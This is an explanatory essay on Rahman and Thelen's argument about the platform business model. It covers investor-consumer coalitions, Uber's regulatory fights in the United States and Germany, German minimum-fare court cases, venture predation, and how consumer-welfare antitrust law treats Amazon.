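# Rahman and Thelen on the Rise of the Platform Business Model

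## What Rahman and Thelen argue about platform firms

Platform firms connect buyers, sellers or workers through their own digital systems and set the terms on which those people deal. Uber matches passengers with drivers, Airbnb matches travelers with places to stay, and Amazon runs a marketplace on which it also sells goods. In *The Rise of the Platform Business Model* (*Politics & Society*, 2019), the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen give a political explanation for the rise of these firms, which most accounts credit to technology and markets. They argue that platform firms depend on an alliance between investors, who want growth, and consumers, who want low prices and convenience, and that this alliance works against labor. They also argue that American institutions supported the alliance more than European ones did and made the resulting inequality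 worse.

Rahman came to the subject through the law of private power. He uses the term infrastructural power for a firm's control over a service that many people and businesses need to operate. *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) groups water, finance and internet access together because so much other activity depends on them. This power is harder to see on a platform, which can look from outside like a loose crowd of independent users, so Rahman divides it into three forms in *Regulating Informational Infrastructure* (2018). Transmission power is control over the movement of goods or data, such as Amazon's control over deliveries. Gatekeeping power is control over an entry point, such as a search engine's control over which websites people find. Scoring power is control over ratings that other people act on. Rahman objects on democratic grounds as much as economic ones.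 In *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, he and the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout argue that private control of essential infrastructure gives a firm "arbitrary, dominating power over the public", which is a problem even if the firm means well.

In her books, Thelen compares capitalist economies to explain why rich democracies under similar pressures organize work, training and welfare so differently. The 2019 article relies throughout on her field's distinction between coordinated market economies, such as Germany's, and economies like that of the United States. In a coordinated market economy, unions and business associations negotiate much of what is left to markets in the United States, including wages and the content of apprenticeships. A company trying to change how an industry works there must deal with organized groups that already have a say in it.

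The joint article grew out of both lines of work. Rahman (2017), in *The On-Demand Economy and the Normative Stakes of Regulating 21st-century Capitalism*, had already treated app-based work as part of a wider change in how businesses are organized, and complained that it had outpaced twentieth-century labor law and economic regulation. The article with Thelen adds a comparison with Europe and the question of whose political support keeps such businesses going.

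Rahman and Thelen have both stayed close to these themes. Rahman was president of the think tank Demos until 2021 and then served in the Biden administration until 2023, including as head of the office that reviews all significant federal regulations. He is now a professor at Cornell Law School, according to Just Security's *K. Sabeel Rahman* profile. His book *Remaking the State*, which the bookseller Books-A-Million dates to November 2026, sets out what a future administrative state should look like. Thelen is still at MIT. Her *Attention, Shoppers!* (2025) traces the consumer half of the 2019 argument back to nineteenth-century mail-order catalogs.

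### Three types of firm

Rahman and Thelen present the platform firm as the latest in a series of leading types of firm. They call it a "new vanguard firm", so their claim is about the companies that set a pattern for others, even though most businesses at any given time look different.

Rahman and Thelen describe the series in terms of coalitions, building on Peter Gourevitch and James Shinn's *Political Power and Corporate Control* (2005), which traces national differences in corporate governance to bargains among owners, managers and workers. Firms tend to protect jobs and keep profits in the business where managers ally with workers, while more of the money goes to shareholders where managers ally with owners. Rahman and Thelen add consumers to these three groups.

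General Motors is the usual example of the consolidated firm, the large mid-twentieth-century corporation that employed its workforce directly. Its shareholders were too many and too scattered to run the company, so salaried managers ran it and paid for expansion largely out of its profits. Workers got a union contract, a pension and a career ladder. Managers accepted this partly because strikes were expensive and partly because they too wanted a large and stable company.

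That settlement broke down in the 1980s, when takeover threats and pay in company stock led managers to focus on the share price. The network-of-contracts firm outsources most of its work to raise that price, which benefits both investors and managers. The sociologist Gerald Davis called the change "Nikefication", after Nike, which designs and markets its products and leaves the manufacturing to contractors. David Weil, an economist who later ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, described it from the workers' side in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014). A hotel chain, for instance, may own the brand and set the rules, including how housekeepers clean a room, while a separate company employs the housekeepers and is responsible for their pay.

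The platform firm inherits its predecessor's use of contracting and takes it further. Uber's drivers have mostly worked as independent contractors, whom the law treats as self-employed and therefore excludes from most employment protections. The hotel housekeeper has an employer somewhere in the chain of contracts, but a driver who is an independent contractor has none, even though the app sets the fare, offers the jobs and collects the ratings. The platform firm differs from its predecessor in how it is financed and who its allies are.

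| | Consolidated firm | Network-of-contracts firm | Platform firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | General Motors | Nike | Uber, Amazon |
| Who controls it | Salaried managers | Shareholders, through managers whose pay follows the share price | Founders and long-term investors |
| How it finances itself | Mainly its own profits | Stock market, with pressure for quick returns | Investors who wait years for a profit |
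| How it treats labor | Direct employment, benefits, career ladder | Outsourcing to suppliers and franchisees | Often independent contractors, supervised by software |
| Which coalition supports it | Managers and workers | Investors and managers | Investors and consumers |

### How the features support one another

Patient capital is money from investors who accept years without profit in return for a later gain. The term comes from research on economies such as Germany's, where long relationships with banks let manufacturers keep skilled workers through a recession. In American platform firms, it instead pays for a long fight over market share and gives workers no security.

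The fight is worth paying for because of network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. A marketplace with more sellers attracts more buyers, who attract more sellers, and a rival with equally good software but fewer users has trouble catching up. The platform firm also has a direct tie to consumers. General Motors reached its buyers through dealers, and Nike long reached most of its customers through shops. A platform firm has each customer's account and history and can contact them on their phone, whether to sell a service or to ask for political support.

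Suppose a ride service opens in a new city and charges $10 for a trip that costs $15 to provide, with investors covering the difference. Low fares bring in passengers, and more passengers mean that drivers spend less time waiting for work, which brings in more drivers. Passengers then wait less too, so the service would now be better than its competitors even at the same price. Because the drivers are contractors, the company buys no cars and guarantees no wages, and it can do the same in fifty cities at once. When the city council proposes to limit the service or require benefits for drivers, many of its own voters already use the app every week. The rules stay loose, which keeps labor cheap. Investors put in more money because they can see the company becoming dominant, and a dominant company will someday be able to raise fares or keep more of each one.

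Each step depends on others, so the chain can break in several places. If passengers and drivers keep two or three apps open and take the best offer, a firm's size protects it less than investors hoped. If the firm runs out of money before its rivals do, its low fares end and its customers' loyalty may end too. Consumers are also a less dependable ally than a union or a trade association, because they haven't joined an organization, they want different things, and some of them are drivers themselves.

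### Why the United States

Rahman and Thelen identify several American conditions that favored this model. Regulation is split among cities, states and federal agencies, so a company can start where the rules are weakest and build a following before a stricter authority acts. The United States also has weak countervailing power, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term for the ability of unions, rival businesses or other organized groups to check a dominant firm. American unions represent a small share of private-sector workers and bargain mostly company by company, which gives them little leverage over a company that says it has no employees.

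American antitrust law judges conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, and in practice often by price. In an interview for MIT News' *Supersize me*, Thelen said that most antitrust theory since the 1960s "valorizes consumer welfare, which is basically defined as price". A company that charges little therefore has a legal advantage from the start, even if it keeps prices down by squeezing suppliers and workers.

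The remaining condition is abundant finance. Venture capitalists and institutional investors in the United States have a lot of money and seek high returns, and a firm that can convince them it will become dominant can draw on that money for a long time.

European countries differ on all these points, to varying degrees and in different ways. Some of the contrast appears in retailing generally. According to MIT News, the United States has ten times as much retail space per person as Germany, and American shopping hours are largely unregulated. In the United States, 22.6 percent of employees earn two-thirds of the national median wage or less, against 13.9 percent in the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. These figures are consistent with the view that the United States puts shoppers ahead of workers, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from antitrust law,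 since minimum wages and union bargaining also differ.

Rahman and Thelen give partial credit to three rival explanations. The first is technology, since Uber could not exist without smartphones, satellite positioning and cheap computing. Much of that technology goes back to American military research spending, which gave American firms an early lead. The United States also has a large home market with one language and one currency, which especially helps businesses that depend on network effects. These factors help explain why the biggest platforms outside China are American. They explain less well why the same company, with the same app, got different terms from authorities in different countries, each with its own rules on who may drive a taxi.

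Thelen's later work strengthens the case against technology as the main cause, but it also weakens part of the 2019 article's argument. In the Ciampi Institute's *Consumers and citizens* interview, she argues that Amazon and other large technology companies use some of the same practices as the mail-order houses and chain stores of the early 1900s, with better data and a global reach. In *Attention, Shoppers!* she argues that American antitrust law has almost always favored large, low-price retailers. If so, politics mattered long before the app, but the alliance between big sellers and their customers is also much older than the platform firm. The article's sequence of three types of firm, with consumers entering only in the last, therefore needs some qualification. A defender could answer that the early chains lacked patient investors and network effects, and that the combination is new.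 That seems right for Uber, but Amazon looks more like a descendant of Sears.

### What would count against the argument

In their 2019 article, Rahman and Thelen draw on existing studies and a few interviews, rather than a new dataset, to build ideal types, a method that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified model of a thing's typical features, used for comparison with real cases. They acknowledge that not every platform has every feature. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because any company that doesn't fit can be treated as an impure example.

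In *Platform companies on the internet as a new organizational form* (2023), Dolata and Schrape point out that the biggest platforms, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Apple, own their data centers, warehouses and patents, and rely mainly on their own employees. Amazon had about 1.6 million employees in 2021, while Uber, which does not count its drivers, had 29,300. Smaller companies such as Netflix, Spotify and Zalando also rely on outside labor far less than Uber does. Dolata and Schrape are criticizing Davis, who took Uber as a sign that the company of the future would be a "web page enterprise" that assembles labor and equipment from outside as needed. The criticism applies less to Rahman and Thelen, whose type depends on investors, market dominance and consumers, all of which Amazon has. Still, outsourcing cannot be what makes a company a platform firm, and the row on labor in the table above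 describes Uber much better than Amazon, whose warehouse staff are employed directly, as General Motors' workers were, but with less security.

The same survey also provides evidence about patient capital. At least six of the fourteen companies for which Dolata and Schrape give figures lost money in 2021, among them Uber, Airbnb and Snap. Investors' patience therefore extends well beyond one famous case, although the pandemic was still hurting travel that year. Two of the six, Spotify and Delivery Hero, are European, so patient investors are evidently not unique to the United States. The argument about finance therefore has to be about how much money is available and how easily a firm can get it.

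Rahman and Thelen's comparative claim, that a platform firm will get worse terms where unions, trade associations and regulators are strong, is the easiest to test. If Uber ended up operating in Germany much as it does in the United States, institutions would matter less than they think, or would only delay the same outcome. Their claim about consumers needs closer evidence, because a city may give way to a platform because voters like it or because the company hired good lobbyists, and both usually happen together. Useful evidence would come from cases in which a well-funded company lost its customers' sympathy and then lost the political fight, or in which lawmakers imposed costly rules on a service that remained popular. Their account of labor would be in doubt if workers won higher pay or benefits from platforms without any loss of support among consumers, since the two groups' interests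 would then conflict less than Rahman and Thelen suppose.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because Uber and Amazon both survived. Many other companies with patient investors, low prices and happy customers failed, and anyone who builds a theory from the survivors can mistake what they had in common for the reason they succeeded. The comparison between countries helps, because the company stays the same while the institutions vary. Uber's different receptions in the United States and Germany are the closest thing the article has to an experiment.

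## Uber in the United States and Germany

Before Uber arrived, American and German taxi markets were much alike. Cities in both countries limited the number of taxis, and existing permit holders wanted to keep those limits. A New York medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, cost about $1.3 million in 2014. Thelen (2018) uses this similarity in *Regulating Uber* to rule out the simplest explanation for what followed, that Uber did well wherever the market was already open.

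### Entry without permission

Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousine drivers. City and state regulators soon ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi business, but it dropped "cab" from its name and kept operating. The bigger change was UberX, which let people without a commercial license drive their own cars. Two smaller rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, had tried this in San Francisco in 2012, and Uber followed once it was clear that nobody would stop them quickly. In 2013 California's utilities commission created a legal category for such services, with rules on insurance and background checks but no cap on the number of cars.

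The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry named this way of doing business in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017). Most large companies lobby, but a regulatory entrepreneur plans from the start to change the law, because the business is built on activity that the law forbids or leaves unclear. Pollman and Barry describe companies that open first, try to grow "too big to ban" before officials act, and then turn their users into a political force. Growing quickly helps because a council that waits two years to ban a service annoys far more of its voters than one that acts in the first month.

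Uber had that time because authority in the United States is divided among cities and states. The company dealt with one council after another, and a city that held out could seem behind the times next to a neighbor that had allowed the service. State legislatures sometimes overruled strict cities. In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million campaigning for a measure to replace the city's fingerprint checks for drivers. Voters rejected it in May 2016, and both companies left the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed a statewide law that overrode Austin's rules, and both returned.

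Uber's best-known political use of its app was in New York in 2015, after Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth in the number of for-hire cars. Uber added a "De Blasio" tab that showed passengers long waits or no cars at all, to illustrate what it said the cap would do, and let them send a protest to the city government from the app. The city dropped the plan within days and commissioned a traffic study. Thelen draws on work by Ruth Berins Collier and colleagues to explain why the tab worked so well. Scattered customers rarely organize, because each has little to gain from the effort. Uber organized them and decided what their message would be.

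### Proposition 22

American unions objected to Uber from early on, mainly because its drivers were independent contractors. The dispute moved slowly through the courts while the company grew. It resurfaced in California, where the state's Supreme Court adopted a stricter test of self-employment in 2018 and the legislature wrote it into law the next year. Under this test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. A ride company clearly has trouble meeting the second condition, because giving rides is its usual business.

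Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers as employees. When a judge ordered them to do so in August 2020, both threatened to suspend service in California, and an appeals court gave them more time. They and delivery companies had already put Proposition 22, a measure to keep app-based drivers as contractors, on the November ballot. The companies spent more than $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents, and Uber sent campaign messages to riders and drivers through its app. The measure passed with nearly 59 percent of the vote.

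The measure also gave drivers some benefits, including a health stipend for those who work enough hours and guaranteed earnings of 120 percent of the minimum wage. The guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a trip to finishing it. With a minimum wage of $16, a driver who is logged in for 40 hours and engaged for 25 of them is guaranteed $480, or $12 for each hour logged in. Drivers also receive a mileage payment, but they have to use it to cover the expenses of running a car.

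A trial judge struck down Proposition 22 in 2021, an appeals court restored almost all of it in 2023, and California's Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in July 2024. The state constitution gives the legislature full power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, and the drivers who sued argued that an initiative could not take that power away. The Supreme Court ruled narrowly that voters share that power. Proposition 22 remains in force, although a 2025 state law lets drivers bargain collectively while they remain contractors.

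Few cases match the investor-consumer alliance more closely. Investors' money paid for the campaign, a public that included millions of customers voted for the measure, and drivers lost the legal status that the legislature had tried to give them. But the effect of customers' loyalty on the vote can't be separated from the effects of the $200 million and the threat to shut the service down. Many drivers also supported the measure because they valued choosing their own hours, so labor was divided.

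### How German taxi companies stopped UberPop

Uber opened in Berlin in January 2013, timing its launch for the city's Fashion Week. It began with a luxury service, which caused little trouble. By April 2014 it was also offering UberPop, the European version of its American service with unlicensed drivers, and Berlin taxi companies immediately went to court. When Uber started in Hamburg that July, an injunction followed within days. Uber responded by announcing launches in Cologne, Stuttgart and Düsseldorf.

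Taxi Deutschland, a national taxi-hailing service, brought the decisive case, suing for a nationwide ban. A Frankfurt court issued an injunction by September 2014. While Uber contested it, taxi companies ran sting operations to catch UberPop drivers, who faced very large fines. In March 2015 the Frankfurt regional court confirmed the ban for all of Germany. The taxi trade had three national associations and was used to acting together, so Uber never got the chance to win over one city and use that success to pressure the next.

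The early injunctions also hurt Uber's business, because a ride service works poorly with few drivers. Suppose idle cars are scattered at random over a city of 300 square kilometers. The average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest car is half the square root of the area per car. With 300 idle cars, that distance is about 500 meters. With 12, it is 2.5 kilometers. Passengers who wait that long go back to taxis, the remaining drivers get fewer trips per hour, and some of them quit, which makes the waits even longer.

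Thelen reports that this happened even in Munich. The shortage of drivers kept Uber from lowering prices and building the loyal following it had in American cities. Investors could have paid for lower fares, but drivers who risked a heavy fine on each trip were harder to persuade with money. When Uber then tried to adapt UberPop to Germany's narrow rules on ride sharing, even fewer drivers were willing to work on those terms. By the time German politicians took a position, few of their voters used Uber regularly enough to defend it.

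Taxi companies had a selfish interest in opposing Uber, but they presented their case well. They described themselves as part of the public transport network and Uber as a rich foreign company that ignored the law. The conservative transport minister and the Social Democratic labor minister both criticized Uber. Some competition officials disagreed. The head of the Federal Cartel Office welcomed Uber's arrival, and the government's expert commission on monopolies warned against defending "outdated business models", but they did not change the outcome.

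Thelen collected 631 newspaper articles about the regulation of Uber (358 American, 184 German and 89 Swedish), published between the company's launch in each country and June 2016. Each article was coded by hand for the issues in dispute and the people and organizations involved. The taxi industry appears in 58 percent of the German articles and 23 percent of the American ones. City governments appear in 28 percent of the American articles, more than any other group, and 11 percent of the German ones. Unions appear in 15 percent of the American articles and 4 percent of the German ones, or about seven German articles.

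These figures measure newspaper coverage, not influence. American unions lost despite getting more coverage than German ones. The sample consists of large newspapers, which may miss local bargaining, and the American figures come from only three of them. The counts do agree with the court record, which shows that taxi businesses brought the important cases. German unions mostly stayed out of the dispute because the courts shut UberPop down before its drivers' employment status became a large issue.

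Taxi businesses, not unions, stopped Uber in Germany. This fits Rahman and Thelen's view that organized groups can check a platform, since rival businesses count as countervailing power. It fits less well with an account in which investors and consumers are allied against labor. The German winners were mostly business owners protecting their permits and fares, and any benefit to drivers' wages was a side effect.

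### Is the customers' loyalty a form of power?

Thelen developed the consumer side of the argument with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, published in *Comparative Political Studies* in 2020. Political scientists usually divide business power into instrumental power, which comes from lobbying, donations and contacts, and structural power, which comes from the fear that a company will invest less or leave. Culpepper and Thelen add platform power, which comes from consumers' reliance on a service. A politician may avoid regulating a platform for fear of angering its users, even if the company has made no threat and given no money.

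Culpepper and Thelen also say when this power should weaken. People are both consumers and citizens, and a scandal or visible harm can lead them to judge a company as citizens, by its effect on workers, privacy or democracy. This makes the idea testable, but a fair test needs some sign of what the public thought before the outcome was known. Otherwise, every victory for a platform could be attributed to platform power and every defeat to people judging it as citizens, and no result could contradict the idea.

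New York comes close to a test of whether having more users makes a platform harder to regulate. In August 2018, three years after the "De Blasio" tab, the city council froze most new licenses for ride-hailing cars and authorized a minimum pay rate for their drivers. The city, mayor and company were the same as in 2015, but far more New Yorkers used the apps. If the number of users were decisive, regulating Uber should have been harder in 2018 than in 2015.

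Timo Seidl examines both episodes in *The Politics of Platform Capitalism*, published in *Regulation & Governance*. He traces the coalitions on each side using discourse network analysis, which maps who makes which public arguments and who shares them. He finds that whether regulation succeeds depends on how broad the coalition behind it is, which in turn depends partly on the story its members tell. In 2015 Uber could present the cap as a favor to taxi owners. By 2018 the streets were more crowded, taxi and app drivers were in financial trouble, and several had killed themselves. The cap now looked like a way to help drivers and reduce traffic, and the complaint about a taxi monopoly had become much less persuasive.

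Seidl's study shows that a large customer base is not enough to secure a platform's power, and that opponents can weaken it. Rather than wait for a scandal to make passengers think as citizens instead of consumers, the drivers who campaigned in New York supplied the facts and the argument themselves. The study does not refute the idea of platform power, since Culpepper and Thelen expect that power to fail when the public sees a harm.

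Jimena Valdez offers a rival account in *The Politics of Uber*, which also compares the United States and Europe. She focuses on infrastructural power, a term Rahman also uses for control over a service on which others depend, and gives less weight to whether customers will fight for the company. If Uber's strength lies in popular support, it should be weak wherever it never built a following. On Valdez's account, Uber can accept local rules, establish itself between passengers and drivers under those rules, and press for changes later. Uber's German history after 2015 looks more like the pattern Valdez describes, although Uber now has German customers to call on as well.

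Public support for regulating technology companies is weak evidence against platform power, because survey respondents give up nothing by expressing it. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2024, 51 percent of American adults wanted more regulation of major technology companies, and only 16 percent wanted less. But in Pew's 2021 survey on gig work, 62 percent saw ride-hailing drivers as independent contractors and 35 percent saw them as employees, which is close to the vote on Proposition 22. A person can want big technology companies regulated and still object to a rule that adds five dollars to the ride home. Culpepper and Thelen's argument requires only that people object to such rules, so a good test would ask about a specific rule and what it would cost consumers.

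### Uber's return and the fight over minimum fares

Uber returned to the German mass market by working with private-hire firms that already had licenses. Uber passes bookings to these firms, which own or lease the cars, hold the permits and employ the drivers. Under German law, a taxi can wait at a rank or pick up passengers on the street, but it must charge the fare that the city sets. A private-hire car can charge any fare but can take only advance bookings, and it must return to base after a trip unless another booking has come in. In December 2019 the Frankfurt court also ruled against an early form of this arrangement, because it found that Uber was itself providing transport without a license. Uber then changed its contracts and continued to operate in Germany.

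In Germany, Uber sets the standards while other companies employ the drivers, much as a hotel chain sets standards for housekeepers employed by a contractor. This gives the drivers an employer, which most American drivers lack, but that employer may be a small company with thin profits and little concern for the rules. In VGH München's *Beschluss v. 07.08.2026* (2026), Bavaria's highest administrative court left one private-hire firm without its license for the time being. The authorities had found signs that the firm systematically evaded the duty to return to base, and they suspected it of breaking the laws on working hours and social insurance.

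Taxi companies now complain mostly about price. A 2021 reform of federal transport law lets cities set minimum fares for private-hire cars. According to the trade magazine Taxi Times, this surprised many taxi owners, whose associations had concentrated on the return-to-base rule. Leipzig tried to use the new power in December 2021, but a court objected to how the city had set the fares, while accepting minimum fares in principle. Heidelberg introduced minimum fares in August 2025, and three larger cities followed in 2026.

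| City | Start | Minimum fare | Main objection of the court | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essen | January 2026 | 7% below the taxi fare | Method of calculation too vague (April) | City suspended the rule |
| Cologne | June 2026 | 20% below the taxi fare | No council vote; rule reached beyond city limits (July) | Bolt and Uber exempt for now; dispute before a higher court |
| Munich | July 2026 | Based on the taxi fare | Rule reached beyond city limits (October) | City suspended the rule |

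Ride services in Munich charged about 40 percent less than taxis on average, according to onvista's *München setzt Mindestpreise für Uber und Co. aus* (2026). A ten-kilometer taxi trip there costs €32.90, so the same trip at that discount would have cost about €20.

All three courts granted interim relief, which rests on a quick judgment of who will probably win. The Essen court called the rule "manifestly unlawful" and confirmed that platforms can challenge such rules themselves, according to OPPENLÄNDER (2026), the law firm that represented the ride company Bolt. The city did not appeal, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Essen Pauses Minimum-Fare Rule for Uber and Bolt After Court Rebuke*. In Cologne, the first order applied only to Bolt and a partner firm, according to Express' *Mietwagenpreise*. Express' *Justiz kassiert Vorschrift* reports that Uber won the same relief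 a week later. The dispute reached the higher administrative court in Münster in August, according to ntv's *Streit um Mindestpreise in Köln erreicht OVG in Münster* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since. Munich lost to five companies at once and said in October that it was considering an appeal.

A city could fix most of the courts' objections by writing a clearer formula, holding a council vote and applying the rule only to trips inside its limits, though that last change would leave out many airport and suburban trips. But better drafting would not save minimum fares if they violate the EU's freedom of establishment, which protects companies from one member state that do business in another, such as Estonia's Bolt. OPPENLÄNDER notes that the Cologne court did not need to decide whether they do. According to the Essen ruling, any new rule would have to address that question.

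The platforms have also begun to appeal to German passengers, as Uber did in New York. Before Essen's vote on minimum fares in September 2025, Uber added an option called "UberTeuert" to its app there, a pun on the German word for overpriced. For a limited time it was the only option riders could book, and it displayed fares about 50 percent higher, according to Particle.news' *Essen Set to Vote on Minimum Ride‑Hailing Fares*. Essen went ahead anyway, and Cologne and Munich followed. After the first Cologne order, Bolt's head in Germany, Christoph Hahn, also said consumers should benefit from more choice and affordable travel and not face prices raised by politicians, Express reports. The companies failed to persuade the city governments but have so far won in court.

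Workers are also divided over minimum fares. Munich's mayor, Dominik Krause, argues that they protect drivers from very low wages and taxi companies from a ruinous price war. Yet many ride-hailing drivers demonstrated against Cologne's plan in March 2026. They may have feared that higher fares would mean fewer trips, which can lead to drivers losing their jobs even if each trip pays better. In an interview with Rittelmeyer (2026), *Taxi und Mietwagen gehören zusammen*, the mobility researcher Andreas Knie says he wants to merge the taxi and private-hire trades, which would end the legal divide behind the dispute.

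Germany still fits part of the 2019 contrast. Unlicensed drivers in their own cars never came back, the people who drive for Uber normally have an employer, and a well-organized taxi trade can still get a large city to act on its behalf. But Thelen attributed Uber's defeat in 2015 to national associations quickly taking the conflict into closed courtrooms, before the company had customers to mobilize. Now the conflict moves from city to city, and the platforms have customers and are the ones going to court. Germany's institutions have had a lasting effect on the kind of company Uber can be there, but they have not yet settled how low its fares may be.

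## Amazon, its investors and competition law

Uber's early American fares often did not cover the cost of the rides, and investors made up the difference for years. Amazon also lost money in its early years. Rahman and Thelen call the money behind both companies patient capital and argue that American competition law left the companies free to spend it on low prices.

### Why investors pay for losses

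In Germany the classic patient investor was a bank. A manufacturer's main bank knew the business well, often owned some of its shares, and would support it through a bad year to keep a long-standing customer. In return it expected steady repayment. The scattered shareholders of mid-century General Motors were patient mainly because they had little choice, and the company usually made a profit and paid dividends. A platform's investors agree to years of planned losses and expect an enormous gain in return.

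Suppose investors put $1 billion into a hypothetical ride company at the start of each of five years and require a return of 20 percent a year. By the end of the fifth year, the first billion must have grown to $2.49 billion, the second to $2.07 billion, and all five to a total of about $8.9 billion. If success were certain, the company would need to be worth only that much. If it has a one-in-four chance of success and is otherwise worthless, it must be worth about $36 billion when it succeeds. A bank that lent the same sums at 5 percent would need only $5.8 billion back.

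If the stock market values the company at 20 times its annual profit, a value of $36 billion requires a profit of $1.8 billion a year. The company would need $36 billion in sales to earn that if competition held profits to 5 percent of sales, but only $9 billion with a 20 percent margin. Few companies earn a margin that high when several rivals offer the same service, so investors look for markets that one company can dominate. They will accept losses, but they push the company to grow fast because each extra year of waiting raises the value they need by a fifth.

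### Whose patience it was

Rahman and Thelen's notes complicate their account of Amazon. Only one venture fund backed the company, investing $8 million before Amazon went public in 1997. Amazon therefore relied mostly on the patience of public shareholders, the group whose demand for quick returns had shaped the network-of-contracts firm. They could have sold on any trading day. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told them in his first annual letter that he would put market leadership ahead of short-term profit. Many accepted this, but the shares lost more than 90 percent of their value between late 1999 and 2001. Amazon survived partly because it had raised €690 million from convertible bonds in February 2000, weeks before the market began to fall.

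Amazon's losses were also small by later standards. They totaled about $3 billion by the end of 2002, roughly Uber's operating loss for 2016 alone. For a decade after its first annual profit, Amazon kept its profits thin by spending on warehouses and new businesses, but it funded much of that spending from its own operations. Shoppers pay at once and Amazon pays its suppliers weeks later, so it can use the cash in between. In this respect Amazon resembles the consolidated firm, which also financed its own growth.

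Uber fits the argument much better. Rahman and Thelen count about $18 billion in funding, $16 billion of it from venture and institutional investors. In *Venture Predation*, the legal scholars Wansley and Weinstein (2023) put the total by the 2019 share offering at about $24 billion. Even for Uber, "patient" needs qualifying. A venture fund must usually return its investors' money after about ten years, and some investors may wait because they cannot easily sell before the company is sold or goes public.

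| | Amazon | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Venture and other private money before the share offering | $8 million from one venture fund | $18 billion to $24 billion, depending on the count |
| Share offering | 1997 | 2019 |
| Losses before the first profitable year | About $3 billion (net, to 2002) | About $31 billion (operating, 2014–2022) |
| First profitable year | 2003 | 2023 |
| Profit in 2025 | $77.7 billion net | $5.6 billion operating; about $10 billion net, nearly half of it from a one-time tax gain |

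Patient investors in Amazon made money, though those who bought in 1997 were betting on a bookshop. More than half of the company's operating profit in 2025 came from renting out computing power, a business it did not start until 2006. Whether Uber's investors did well depends on when they bought. Uber's operating profits from 2023 to 2025 total about $9.5 billion, less than a third of its earlier losses. Its shares rose from $45 in the initial public offering to a little over $80 at the end of 2025. That gain of about 9 percent a year is less than a fund tracking the S&P 500 earned over the same period.

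### Cashing out early

Early investors did far better, and Wansley and Weinstein build their theory on that difference. In traditional predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals leave, then raises prices to recoup its losses. In what they call venture predation, the early investors sell their shares before the company raises prices. They only need to find buyers who believe that the company will someday recoup its losses.

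Suppose that after three years the invented ride company appears to have a one in two chance of success. A new investor who wants the same 20 percent return would value it at more than $10 billion, after allowing for the $2 billion that investors still have to put in. The early investors, who have put in $3 billion, could sell for more than three times that amount, although the company hasn't made a profit.

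Benchmark, a venture firm, invested $9 million in Uber in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion. Wansley and Weinstein describe a similar outcome at the office-rental company WeWork, where Benchmark made about 15 times its money through early sales, while the Japanese investor SoftBank invested or lent more than $20 billion and lost most of it. At the scooter company Bird, the founder sold $44 million of shares nine months after the first scooters appeared. WeWork and Bird both filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Eager investors and low prices gave neither company lasting dominance. WeWork did come to dominate the market for shared offices, but it had hardly any network effects to protect its position, since a new tenant in Indonesia does not benefit one in Texas. Patient investors evidently sometimes fund a company that has little prospect of a lasting monopoly.

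One objection is that rational buyers would see through this. Wansley and Weinstein answer that even a small chance of owning the next Google can justify a high price. Another objection is that every platform has to subsidize its first users to get network effects started. They accept this, but say Uber's subsidies continued well after it had enough drivers and passengers and were aimed at particular rivals. Uber employees created fake Lyft accounts to learn what Lyft was paying nearby drivers, then outbid it.

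They are less convincing when they say that Uber had no lasting advantage besides its subsidies. Many cities capped taxi numbers, so a service that could add cars freely would have shortened waits even at full price. They wrote just as Uber reported its first operating profit, which they doubted would last. It has lasted, but that doesn't show whether Uber is efficient or is now recouping its losses. American ride fares rose 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021, though a shortage of drivers explains some of that. In either case, the investor-consumer alliance looks temporary, because passengers gain while investors are paying for market share, but their interests diverge once investors want their money back.

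### How low prices became a legal defense

American courts were once hard on companies that cut prices. In *Utah Pie* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a frozen-pie maker in Salt Lake City against three national companies that had undercut it, although the local company was still profitable. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork, a law professor and later a federal judge, argued that such rulings protected weak businesses at customers' expense and that courts should pursue only "consumer welfare". Bork meant something closer to total wealth, including companies' profits, but judges and officials mostly took the phrase to mean low prices, high output and good quality.

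The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979, and the Justice Department built it into its merger guidelines in 1982. Officials would define a market by asking whether a single seller of everything in it could profitably raise prices, typically by 5 percent. They would oppose mergers likely to let companies keep prices above the competitive level. The test did not consider effects on small suppliers or on the political influence of large companies.

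The law on predatory pricing changed for related reasons. The economist John McGee argued in 1958 that a predator with most of the market loses more than its victims do, and that the victims can return once it raises prices. In 1971, Roland Koller examined 26 federal cases that plaintiffs had won and found that predation had worked in only four. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove that a company had priced below cost and was likely to recoup the loss. The relevant cost is generally that of supplying additional units, which leaves out most of a company's fixed spending (Competition Policy International, 2023). According to Cernak's *Predatory Pricing*, plaintiffs have almost never met this standard, although a claim against Uber survived an early attempt to dismiss it.

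Lina Khan showed what this meant for Amazon in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", which the *Yale Law Journal* published in 2017 while she was still a student. Her best-known example is Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. After Quidsi declined to sell itself, Amazon cut diaper prices by up to 30 percent and was reportedly ready to lose $100 million in three months. Amazon bought Quidsi in 2010. A court that looked only at diaper prices would have seen customers getting a bargain. Khan argued that Amazon could recoup such losses years later and on other products, or through the fees it charges sellers, and that a court applying the *Brooke Group* test would miss this. She also objected to Amazon competing with the businesses that depend on its marketplace.

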